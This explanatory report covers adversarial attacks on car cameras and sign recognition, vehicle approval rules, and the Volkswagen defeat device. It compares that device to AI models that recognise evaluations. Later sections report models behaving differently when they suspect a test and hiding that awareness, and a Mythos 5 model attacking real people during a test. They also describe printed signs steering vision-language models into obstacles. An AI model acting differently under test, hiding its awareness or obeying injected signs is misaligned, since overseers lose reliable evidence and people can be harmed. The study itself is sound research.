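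An authority therefore seems to have the legal power to attack the perception system, but it has no duty to do so and little practical help. Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues give guidance on the authority's tests in some detail, but none on the cyber security requirement. An authority that decided to test altered signs would have to choose the attacks, justify the pass criterion and probably defend both against the maker's objections.

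### UN Regulation 185 and the safety case

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the countries party to the treaty, which gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted under the treaty and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it was expected to enter into force about a month after the forum adopted it, which is sooner than the treaty procedure allows.

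According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the regulation relies more on the maker's safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the shuttle, the main claim might be that it obeys speed limits throughout its district. The maker could support this with two narrower claims, that the camera reads signs correctly and that a stored map catches any misreadings, and give test results for each. An assessor can then look for the weakest part of the argument. For example, if the maker tested the camera only on clean signs, the results don't show that it reads altered ones correctly.

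This makes a safety case better than test reports alone, because it shows what each test is meant to prove. It also suits systems that change through software updates, since the maker can see which claims an update affects. But an assessor can more easily spot a claim with poor evidence than a claim the maker left out. If the shuttle's safety case never mentions attackers, every part of it could be sound and the shuttle could still misread a doctored sign.

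The assessor may also run tests, which the regulation calls confirmatory testing. Their value depends on who chooses the scenarios and what the tests are meant to confirm. Two April 2026 proposals for the official guidance describe these points differently.

The European Commission's *ADS* (2026) would let the assessor choose test scenarios based on the system's description, its safety concept and the claims in its safety case. Tests could take place within the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. For example, an assessor could test a maker's claim that its shuttle resists altered signs.

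SAE's *ADS* (2026) proposed that confirmatory testing should verify the accuracy of the maker's own testing. An assessor who wanted further scenarios would ask the maker for more evidence under agreed protocols. This has some advantages, because the maker has the equipment and knows the system, and agreed protocols make results easier to compare between countries. But it has the same limitation as Italy's practice of repeating selected cyber security tests: it can't reveal an attack that the maker never tried.

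The Commission's proposal also allows confirmatory tests in simulation, provided they stay within the simulator's capabilities. Simulation is sensible for dangerous traffic situations, but it could give misleading results for attacks on cameras, because a simulator shows only the effects its designers included. For example, a simulator that models only visible light would not reveal that a camera was vulnerable to infrared.

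The guidance was still unfinished in 2026. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a May draft, covers the structure of safety cases and approaches to confirmatory testing, and adds no new obligations. A version was due to go to the forum's working party in September, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

A proposal in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would align the reporting of cyber security problems with Regulation No. 155 wherever that regulation applies. It would also widen one category of reportable problem from compromised safety-relevant control units to any cyber security threat identified to such a unit. Makers would then report some weaknesses before anyone exploited them. But the wording still concerns threats to the vehicle's electronics, so it would be debatable whether a maker had to report a newly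 published sign attack.

### The human driver as a pass mark

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, criticised the lack of guaranteed independent checks in its response to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for comments on a sister regulation that countries without type approval can adopt. Consumer Reports supports safety cases, but warns that without "meaningful independent evaluation" they could become a documentation exercise in which the maker alone decides whether its system is safe enough. It wants NHTSA to evaluate the claims itself, require independent experts to do so, or find another way to prevent unreviewed self-certification.

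This warning applies most directly to the American system of self-certification. UN Regulation No. 185 requires an authority to assess the safety case, so someone outside the company will at least read it. It will depend on the authority whether that person also tries to prove it wrong.

The sister regulation requires a system to be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports objects that this benchmark is insufficient without objective criteria. For altered signs, however, a practical test could be to show the same signs to a group of drivers and to the vehicle. If nearly all the drivers read a sign correctly and the vehicle didn't, the vehicle would fall short of the human standard on that sign. Nobody would need to decide how large a sticker the vehicle should tolerate.

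The public would probably welcome a "vision test" for automated vehicles. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported one and another 20% somewhat supported it. The question described a test of whether a vehicle detects and responds to other vehicles, people and objects as well as a human driver would. Adversarial attacks could be a natural addition to such a test.

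### Why the AI Act's rule on adversarial examples stops short of cars

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act already requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to make a model err. A sticker that changes a speed limit sign from 30 to 80 fits that description.

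The Act's high-risk category includes AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, which would seem to include software that drives a vehicle. Under Article 2(2), however, only a handful of the Act's provisions apply to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Section B of Annex I, and Article 15 isn't among them. Those laws include the EU's main regulation on vehicle type approval and its general vehicle safety regulation, (EU) 2019/2144.

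These industries are excluded because they already have their own approval systems, and a second one could impose overlapping or conflicting demands. Instead, the AI Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into account when it adopts new detailed rules under existing vehicle law (Regulation 2019/2144) for AI that serves as a safety component. The rules for self-driving vehicles fall into this category, so a future amendment could cover adversarial examples. In its reasons for the March 2026 amendment, the Commission cited valet parking and alignment with UN definitions, and didn't mention the AI Act.

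The Digital Omnibus, a package that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Carmakers will still have no direct duty under Article 15 when those dates arrive.

If the Commission copied the wording of Article 15 into the vehicle rules, a maker could no longer leave altered signs out of its analysis by treating them as neither a driving hazard nor a cyber threat. The maker would have to consider protective measures, which the authority could then check. Article 15 requires the maker to build in defences but doesn't require an independent tester to attack them, so the Commission would have to add that duty separately.

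## What attacks on production cars have found

No approval rule requires it, but independent researchers have attacked cars' cameras for years, often on models anyone can buy. Their results give some idea of whether makers' robustness claims would hold up under testing. Early attacks worked very well on a few products. A broader study then found that most published attacks failed on commercial systems, but a newer attack has since fooled two production cars almost every time.

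### Stickers, tape and projected signs

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) made the altered stop sign famous. Black and white stickers made a sign-recognition model give the attackers' chosen wrong answer in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. However, the vehicle only carried the camera. The attack targeted a classifier, which names the object in a picture, whereas a car also needs a detector to find the sign in the scene. A reply from the same year was titled *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), but later attacks have fooled detectors too.

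*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed-limit signs. The same year, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* described how stickers on the road made a Tesla steer into the oncoming lane.

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) covers tests on two 2016 Teslas with cameras from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems. The team began with four stickers designed to fool its own laboratory model, then gradually removed them. One short strip of black tape still made the car read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. When the driver switched on cruise control in a particular way, the car began accelerating towards 85 mph, and the driver braked. The laboratory model had needed several carefully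 placed stickers, so in this case the laboratory work understated the product's weakness.

Other attackers used light. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues inserted a false stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for half a second, and Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. Vumetric's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* (2020) reports that, in the same research, a Tesla Model X braked suddenly for a projected image of a person and veered towards oncoming traffic when it followed projected lane markings.

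### How the makers replied

Tencent's lab had also broken into Autopilot's software and steered a car with a wireless gamepad. Tesla replied that it had already fixed the main vulnerability in security updates in 2017 and 2018. But it announced no fix for the lane stickers, which it called "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so.

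Mobileye gave similar replies. It said a human could also have misread the taped sign, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*. When a researcher showed the company that its camera accepted projected signs, it insisted there was no exploit and no vulnerability, according to an account in Ben-Gurion University's *Signs from above*. McAfee found that neither company planned to change the existing cameras, although Mobileye said its newer versions dealt with the problem. In what McAfee called very limited testing, a 2020 car with the newer camera was not fooled by the tape.

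None of those who replied claimed that the attacked camera resists tampering. Tesla's argument about lane stickers depends on the driver catching the error, which was reasonable for driver assistance in 2019, but a maker of driverless shuttles can't use it. A tester could easily check Mobileye's argument about the tape by showing the taped sign to drivers.

### Why most published attacks failed on commercial systems

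These demonstrations each covered one or two products, and teams are more likely to publish when they succeed in fooling a car. In the study that distinguished hiding attacks from appearing attacks, Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore tested a range of published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. An attack worked every time against certain functions, but the attack failed in 28 of the 30 cases they tried.

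UC Irvine (2025), where several of the team worked, described the study to the public in more alarming terms. Its announcement said the study showed the "low cost and ease" of sticker attacks, which could make cars detect signs that weren't there or miss real ones, leading to potentially dangerous driving. Both effects are possible, but the announcement gave readers little idea of how often the attacks failed.

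One reason for the failures is that researchers usually develop an attack on a model they can inspect and hope it transfers to the car's own model, which they can't inspect. An attack can fit the first model so closely that it works on few others. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this for SIB, a 2019 attack that makes a detector report a stop sign where there is none. SIB succeeded in 98.6% of test images on the model its designers had used, but in less than 5% on most of the other models.

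This also helps explain why an attack can be reliable against one function and useless elsewhere. A car may recognise speed-limit signs well but not recognise stop signs at all, and two cars may have learned to recognise the same sign from different images. If one system relies on the same visual features as the attacker's model, the attack can work on every drive. A tester who checks only the speed-limit function therefore learns little about the car's other functions.

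### How a car's memory changes the result

Wang and colleagues identified another likely cause, which they call spatial memorization. Many commercial systems remember a sign after detecting it and keep acting on it even if the camera no longer detects it. Academic studies usually count the share of video frames in which an attack succeeds, but in a system that remembers signs, one frame can determine whether the attack works.

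Suppose a camera captures N frames as the car approaches, and the system remembers any sign it detects once. If the frames were independent, the chances of success would be:

hiding attack = (share of frames in which the real sign is hidden)^N

appearing attack = 1 − (share of frames in which the false sign goes undetected)^N

Accepting a sign after a single detection protects a car against missing real signs but makes it more vulnerable to false ones. With 30 frames, a hiding attack that works in 90% of them would succeed on only about 4% of drives, because the car needs to detect the real sign in just one frame. An appearing attack that works in only 10% of frames would succeed on about 96% of drives. The actual difference is probably smaller, because neighbouring frames are similar and a car may require several detections before it accepts a sign.

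Wang and colleagues built new measures of success that account for memory, and found that some conclusions in earlier papers no longer held. If a car's memory still holds a false sign from the previous run, the next run will seem to succeed whatever the camera detects. Ma and colleagues therefore drove each car away from the site after every run and made sure its memory had cleared.

### A newer attack that transferred

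Ma and colleagues used an image generator to create posters that look like graffiti or advertising to people but that detectors identify as a particular traffic sign. They developed the posters on an openly available model, without access to the software in the cars they later attacked. In outdoor tests, with a camera set up like those in an industrial self-driving system, detectors identified the posters as the intended sign in 83.3% of frames. At night, the false stop sign was detected in 47.8% of frames and the false speed limit sign in 96.6%.

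The team then tested two production cars from leading brands on a sunny afternoon. The target signs were a 5 km/h speed limit and a children-crossing warning. For each set-up, a driver took the car past the poster ten times while an observer in the back watched the displays. The false sign appeared in 97% of all runs. The team did not name the brands, so that the makers could deal with the problem.

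Mobileye's defence that people might misread the sign too is weak here. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that one of the new images contained a real sign, against 90% for images of genuine signs. Further tests suggested that the difference arises because people depend heavily on the words on a stop sign, while the models depend more on its shape and colour.

This result shows that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. Ma and colleagues also compared their attack with SIB, an older one, on eight detectors, pasting the false signs into 1,000 varied scenes. Six of the eight detectors had played no part in developing either attack. On those six, SIB succeeded in an average of 6% of cases and the new attack in 81%. A tester with only SIB would have concluded that all six were fairly robust, even though they were vulnerable to a better attack.

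Wang's 28 failures may have a similar explanation, at least in part. The new study doesn't prove this, because it tested only two cars and two kinds of sign, and it used appearing attacks, which benefit from a car's memory. The brands are also hidden, so readers can't tell whether the earlier attacks failed on the same systems.

An attack that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 26% (at 95% confidence, with independent runs). More runs would narrow that range, but only for that attack. Assessing robustness more generally requires adaptive attacks, which researchers also use against language models.

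The study also tested defences. One tool for spotting suspicious images left 97% of genuine signs readable but still let the attack succeed 83% of the time. Another cut the attack's success rate to 44% but left only 4% of genuine signs readable. An inspector who only confirmed that a car had the first tool would approve a defence that barely worked against this attack.

### From a misread sign to dangerous driving

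When a dashboard shows a false sign, one component has misread something, but the car may not act on it. Before the misreading can affect the brakes, it must pass through software that tracks objects from frame to frame, a planner that decides what the car should do, and a controller that carries out the decision, and each may filter it out. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the full driving system.

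The distance at which an attack works often matters, because if the detector is fooled only just before the car passes a false sign, the car has no time to respond. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, a self-driving car approached a false stop sign ten times from different starting positions. It stopped every time with the new attack, but never with SIB or two versions of another older attack. In outdoor tests, the new attack worked from as far as 30 metres, while SIB became effective only at about 15 metres.

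A laboratory result on a bare model can therefore greatly overstate the danger to the product. McAfee's tape shows that it can also understate the danger, so a regulator cannot apply a simple correction and has to test the attack on the whole car. The test should also record what the car does. The 97% figure comes from displays and the unnecessary stops happened only in simulation, so neither shows how often those two cars would have braked.

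### Vehicles that read instructions

Some developers want vehicles to use vision-language models, which interpret images and respond in text. These models can handle unusual situations that a conventional system never learned, such as a worker holding a handwritten sign, but they can also read signs that an attacker wrote.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this on a small robotic car. They parked another robot in its path, so the correct decision was to stop, and put up a printed sign telling it to proceed. They then gave photographs from the car's camera to two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL, and recorded how often each chose to drive forward:

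| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the robot ahead and the risk of a collision, but cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe to proceed. Better image recognition wouldn't fix this, because the model identified the scene correctly but relied on the wrong source. Burbano and colleagues point out that a vehicle can't verify the identity of everyone who holds up a sign on a public street. They think the vehicle must judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation.

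In one traffic scene, a sign reading "Proceed" failed until the researchers changed its colours. Without any sign, InternVL would still have driven into the obstacle 17% of the time, an error rate already too high for a real vehicle. The attack added 25 to 37 percentage points to that rate.

These figures count wrong decisions about photographs, so they don't show how often a moving car would crash. The "81.8% success on driverless cars" reported in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) comes from research software that answered questions about images from a public driving dataset. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tests an attack that uses images displayed on a car in front to lead a vehicle to a destination the attacker chooses. Those tests used a simulator and a small model car, and neither study attacked a production car.

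### Whether any attack disproved an approved claim

For an experiment to show that an authority had approved a false claim, the car would need approval under UN Regulation No. 155, its maker would need to have claimed resistance to that kind of attack, and the attack would have to defeat the claim. The experiments on commercial products fall short at the first step:

| Experiment | Product | Approved under Regulation No. 155? | Effect |
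|---|---|---|---|
| *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* | Commercial sign-recognition system | No, too early | Misread speed limits |
| Tencent Keen Security Lab | Tesla with Autopilot | No, too early | Entered the oncoming lane |
| McAfee | 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X | No, too early | Accelerated towards 85 mph |
| Nassi and colleagues | Tesla Model X and Mobileye 630 | No, too early | Tesla stopped for a false sign |
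| Wang and colleagues | Sign recognition in several commercial cars | Unknown; not needed in the United States | Attack worked in 2 of 30 cases |
| Ma and colleagues | Two production cars, brands hidden | Unknown | False sign on the display in 97% of runs |

The older attacks caused the most dangerous driving, but on cars built before the regulation took effect. The recent attacks are more relevant to cars now on sale, but they tested sign recognition. Nobody outside the companies and authorities can easily check what the makers claimed, and some makers may have claimed nothing about altered signs.

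The experiments show that a claim of resistance to false signs would have been false for at least two recent production cars, but not that any authority certified a false claim. Ma and colleagues succeeded without the details of the maker's neural network, which suggests that a maker would underestimate the risk if it assumed that an attacker needs them.

### Real attacks and who could run the tests

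There is little sign that criminals use these methods. Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in Tencent's report, and the phantom-attack researchers said in 2020 that nobody had yet encountered such attacks in the wild. The 2025 and 2026 studies described here are all experiments. One explanation, which Security Affairs quotes from the phantom research, is that attackers risk exposing their identity when they prepare the scene. Projectors and hacked billboards reduce that risk because the attacker can stay away from the scene.

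The lack of known cases is reassuring about the present danger, but it is weak evidence of robustness. Such attacks are hard to detect afterwards, which may partly explain why none are known. In 2020, McAfee itself concluded that harm was feasible but called the work "highly academic".

Independent tests on finished cars would be practical. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that Euro NCAP, a consumer safety programme, already buys and rates cars on the market, and that newer vehicle rules let authorities retest production cars under a wide range of conditions. They also warn that makers can tune a system to respond to standard test objects without making it safer in real traffic, so a programme that tests cars with false signs would have to keep changing the signs. Ma and colleagues' test required a car, a 60-centimetre poster and ten passes for each set-up, which costs little compared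 with the crash tests that cars already undergo.

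## Diesel emissions cheating and AI models that recognise tests

Showing an altered sign to a finished car is a cheap test, but it is useful only if the car behaves the same way on the road. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars that behaved differently in tests than on the road. They passed official checks in which technicians ran the engines and measured the exhaust. Many AI models can now tell a test from ordinary use, which raises a similar doubt about attack tests on chatbots.

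### How the engine software recognised the laboratory

An emissions test takes place on a chassis dynamometer, which holds the car still while its wheels turn. The car follows a published speed profile second by second. One such profile, the American city cycle, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Because the profile is fixed and public, any laboratory can repeat the test and compare results. But Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It* that the carmaker therefore also knows exactly what the test will look like.

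A defeat device makes emission controls less effective in normal driving. Volkswagen's was in the engine control unit's software. It tracked measurements such as time and distance travelled, and switched off some of the emission controls if the measurements didn't fit a standard test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also listed steering wheel position and air pressure among its inputs, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A car on a dynamometer can cover many kilometres without anyone turning the steering wheel, which hardly ever happens on a road.

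The controls had drawbacks that Volkswagen wanted to avoid. One control feeds exhaust gas back into the engine to reduce nitrogen oxides (NOx), the main pollutant in this case, but this produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. Contag and colleagues cite a legal complaint in which New York's attorney general alleged that the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal driving, when the rules required 120,000.

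Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the control unit, had created the defeat device and that Volkswagen had enabled it. They also found a timer-based device in the Fiat 500X. They searched 926 versions of engine software with a tool built to recognise Volkswagen's device and identified 406 potential defeat devices.

A dirty car with this software passed the laboratory test about as reliably as a clean one, so the likelihood ratio for a pass was close to 1. The instruments accurately measured real emissions, but for these cars the test provided no more evidence than a paper check.

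### Three diesel cars in California

The cars' behaviour came to light because the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to take road measurements of European-designed diesels sold in the United States. Slides from the university's engine centre, CAFEE (2019), put the award at about $69,000, name the three cars and add that "serendipity played a major role".

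*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes through cities, along highways and up and down hills. California's air regulator tested two of the cars on the standard cycle in its laboratory. The NOx limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

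| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it on the hilly route | Not tested |

The road tests began with warm engines, which should have kept emissions down. But a high reading on the road didn't prove that anyone had cheated, as the BMW's result on the hills suggests. Carder told WVU Today (*WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges*, 2017) that a trip average three or four times the laboratory figure would be no surprise, but that 20 times the figure indicated a different control strategy. The researchers couldn't establish whether regulators had already agreed to that strategy.

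The Passat also made a longer trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways. On flat stretches with cruise control at 120 km/h, its emissions stayed within the limit. The car would have passed a road test confined to those conditions, so the team had to vary the driving as well as leave the laboratory.

The EPA formally accused Volkswagen in September 2015. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the case covered about 590,000 cars in the United States from model years 2009 to 2016. The smaller engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx and the larger ones up to nine times. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and pay $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices in its own test programmes.

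### What the European Union changed

The EU's most direct response was to add a road test to type approval. In this real driving emissions (RDE) test, a car carries portable instruments on public roads, as in the West Virginia study. Makers had to use the test from 2017. At first a new diesel could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and the EU later tightened this allowance. The maker must also ensure that the car stays within the road limits throughout its normal life.

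A second problem was that some reductions in emission control are legal. ICCT (2019) lists cold starts, safety and preventing damage to the engine or exhaust system as grounds for an exemption. The EU calls software that changes the controls in such conditions an auxiliary emission strategy, and makers must now disclose these strategies. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023), newer types of car must also signal through the diagnostic port when one is running. The maker must write a documentation package that independent testers can request and use to judge whether high emissions come from a declared strategy or possibly from a defeat device. The European Commission also publishes a yearly list of any strategies that authorities have rejected.

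Disclosure alone wouldn't have stopped Volkswagen. US rules already required makers to list and justify every auxiliary device when they applied for a certificate (ICCT, 2016), and a company willing to cheat can leave one off the list. But disclosure makes a road test much more informative. Carder's team could not tell an agreed strategy from a hidden one, whereas a tester with the documentation package can, and the maker will find it hard to justify a large excess in emissions that no declared strategy explains.

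The EU also opened the testing of cars already in use to qualified third parties, including independent laboratories, and makers must supply the information these testers need. For approval tests, the maker provides the cars, about a dozen or more pre-production vehicles according to EUbusiness, and could prepare them with special care. An outside tester can instead use a car that someone has driven for years.

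According to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*, Regulation 2018/858 requires each country to test at least one vehicle on the market for every 40,000 newly registered the year before, and never fewer than five. A country with 2 million registrations must therefore run at least 50 tests a year. That is few for the number of models on sale, and the tests cover other requirements besides emissions. But a defeat device is in every car of a type, so one well-chosen test can expose hundreds of thousands of cars.

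The European Union's regulation also requires the Commission to test vehicles itself, and allows it to fine makers up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle. The maximum fine for as many cars as Volkswagen sold with defeat devices in the United States would be €17.7 billion. The Commission's role is important because a national authority may be reluctant to find fault with a car it approved, or with a large local employer.

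None of this helps much yet with altered road signs, because market surveillance checks cars against existing rules, which set no pass mark for such signs.

### Whether emissions and enforcement improved

Most diesel cars from before the reform would have failed the new road test. An ICCT white paper collected road measurements of Euro 6 diesels, the newest generation at the time. Only 10% of the measurements were within the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, and another 16% were within 2.1 times that limit, the first and most lenient road allowance. About three-quarters exceeded even that allowance, including 13% that were at least ten times the laboratory limit.

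This suggests that carmakers had to cut their cars' emissions to keep selling them, at least in the conditions the road test covers. It is an inference from the rule, and measurements of newer cars would be better evidence. But it does show that the road test can distinguish clean diesels from dirty ones, which the laboratory test had largely failed to do.

Enforcement is harder to judge. National checks on cars already sold were "virtually non-existent" before the reform, according to EUbusiness, so any legal minimum was an improvement. But the number of tests doesn't show how many cheats they catch. Independent researchers were still finding suspicious cars years after the scandal. In 2019 the ICCT reported that two models, the C180 and C200, probably contained several defeat devices. A separate ICCT analysis of diesels built before the road test found suspicious NOx levels in 77% to 100%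 of tests and vehicle averages, depending on the group. Its data included 1,400 tests by government authorities, so they had evidence of a problem well beyond Volkswagen.

### How well AI models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure it systematically, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked the models which were which.

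The score, called AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with newer models and a different method. They used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and chose the questions separately for each model, because a question that works well on one model may hardly work on another. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

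Li and colleagues also found that every model used as a judge rated real conversations written by Claude, Anthropic's model, as more natural than conversations written by its competitors. A study that mixes transcripts from several models can therefore measure writing style as well as awareness, and this flaw could affect earlier comparisons.

Both studies asked the models outright whether they were being tested. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly. Tests before release give some idea of what models do without being asked. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether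 a model behaves as its developers intend.

That figure is striking, but a model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it without acting on it. It would also help to know how often the same thought appears during ordinary work. If it appears all the time, it does little to distinguish tests from real use.

Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and another model judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It judged that this had happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether these choices made the model look safer or less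 safe, or by how much.

Testers also cannot rely on a model to mention its suspicions. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations and disclosed its awareness more often. The number of suspicions a model writes down can therefore fall even as it recognises more tests.

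### When suspicion distorts a robustness test

Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests, which inflated their safety scores. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which mentioning a test had only a limited effect. Some of the disagreement may come from studying different models and tasks. A correlation between mentioning a test and refusing is also hard to interpret, because a blatantly harmful request may both look like a test and be easy to refuse.

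Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are more convincing. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), head of the testing company Apollo Research, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness from a model and decreased when they added it.

For a jailbreak test, the size of the distortion depends on two differences:

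distortion = (share of attacks that look like a test during testing − share that look like one in real use) × (attack success rate without suspicion − attack success rate with suspicion)

Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time when the model does not suspect a test and 5% of the time when it does. The model suspects a test in 80% of the tester's attempts but in only 10% of real attacks. The tester will measure an attack success rate of 8%, while real attackers will succeed 18.5% of the time. The test understates the real rate by 10.5 percentage points, which is the difference in how often the model suspects a test (0.7) times the difference in attack success rates (15 points).

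Even if a model recognises every test, its robustness score isn't distorted if it refuses at the same rate whether or not it suspects one. The score also isn't distorted if the model suspects a test as often with real attackers as with testers, which may happen because a crude jailbreak looks much the same from either. The 96% figure alone is therefore not enough to work out how far to correct a robustness score.

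An input filter usually runs separately from the model, so its performance need not depend on whether the model recognises a test. If a filter in the example stops 90% of attacks in both settings, the tester will measure an attack success rate of 0.8%, while real attackers will achieve 1.85%. The test still understates the real rate by the same proportion, but the gap is now only about one percentage point, and the tester has measured the filter's contribution correctly. The tester still needs fresh attacks, in case the filter's developers trained it on the usual ones.

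A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. During a cyber security evaluation at the AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

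They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model recognised the test. For robustness claims, this means evaluation awareness mainly makes a pass weaker evidence. If a tester obtains dangerous instructions from a chatbot, the safeguards have failed on that attempt whether or not the model recognised the test, much as a diesel that fails in the laboratory is unlikely to be clean on the road.

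### Deliberate cheating and learned behaviour

Volkswagen's deception was intentional. People wrote the software and enabled it, and the company kept selling the cars. An AI model could learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company programming it to. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. They also cite work in which OpenAI's o3 learned to reason about the testing process during training meant only to improve its abilities. A model that earns rewards for satisfying a grader could plausibly learn to pay attention to signs that it is being graded.

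This affects which diesel reforms would carry over to AI. A carmaker can list its auxiliary strategies because its engineers or suppliers wrote them. An AI company may not know that its model refuses more often when it is being tested, so a duty to disclose such behaviour would achieve little without a duty to look for it. Large fines can deter a company from cheating, but they affect behaviour that nobody chose only indirectly, by giving the company a reason to look for it.

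Investigators of AI models also have less direct evidence than those who examined diesel cars. Contag and colleagues could find the defeat device in the engine software and read the conditions that triggered it. Researchers can partly detect test awareness inside AI models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple statistical tools could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by the internal activity of all six models studied. But this shows only that a model represents the difference, and researchers still have to compare its behaviour on the two kinds of prompt to learn whether it acts on that difference.

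The two cases could become harder to distinguish. A company that learns its model behaves better in tests, and then publishes the results without disclosing this, would mislead regulators even though it never designed the behaviour.

### Remedies for a product that recognises tests

The most direct solution is to make the test more realistic, and this worked for diesels. A car's software can't easily distinguish a road test from a drive to work, because both take place on the same roads. For AI models, OpenAI researchers have proposed taking real conversations, removing the original model's last reply and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remained even when they replaced nine messages, so the new model might still detect something odd. Real conversations also contain few serious attacks, and adding one makes the conversation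 less natural.

Realism also makes it riskier to test models that act as agents. The more closely a test environment resembles the real world, or connects to it, the more harm a misbehaving model can do there. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model had real targets during a test.

Unannounced tests stop a company from submitting a specially tuned version of its product or choosing a favourable week. But they wouldn't have caught Volkswagen if the inspectors had used the standard test cycle, because the software was always running and reacted to the driving pattern. Similarly, a language model recognises a test from its input text, so it makes little difference whether its maker received notice.

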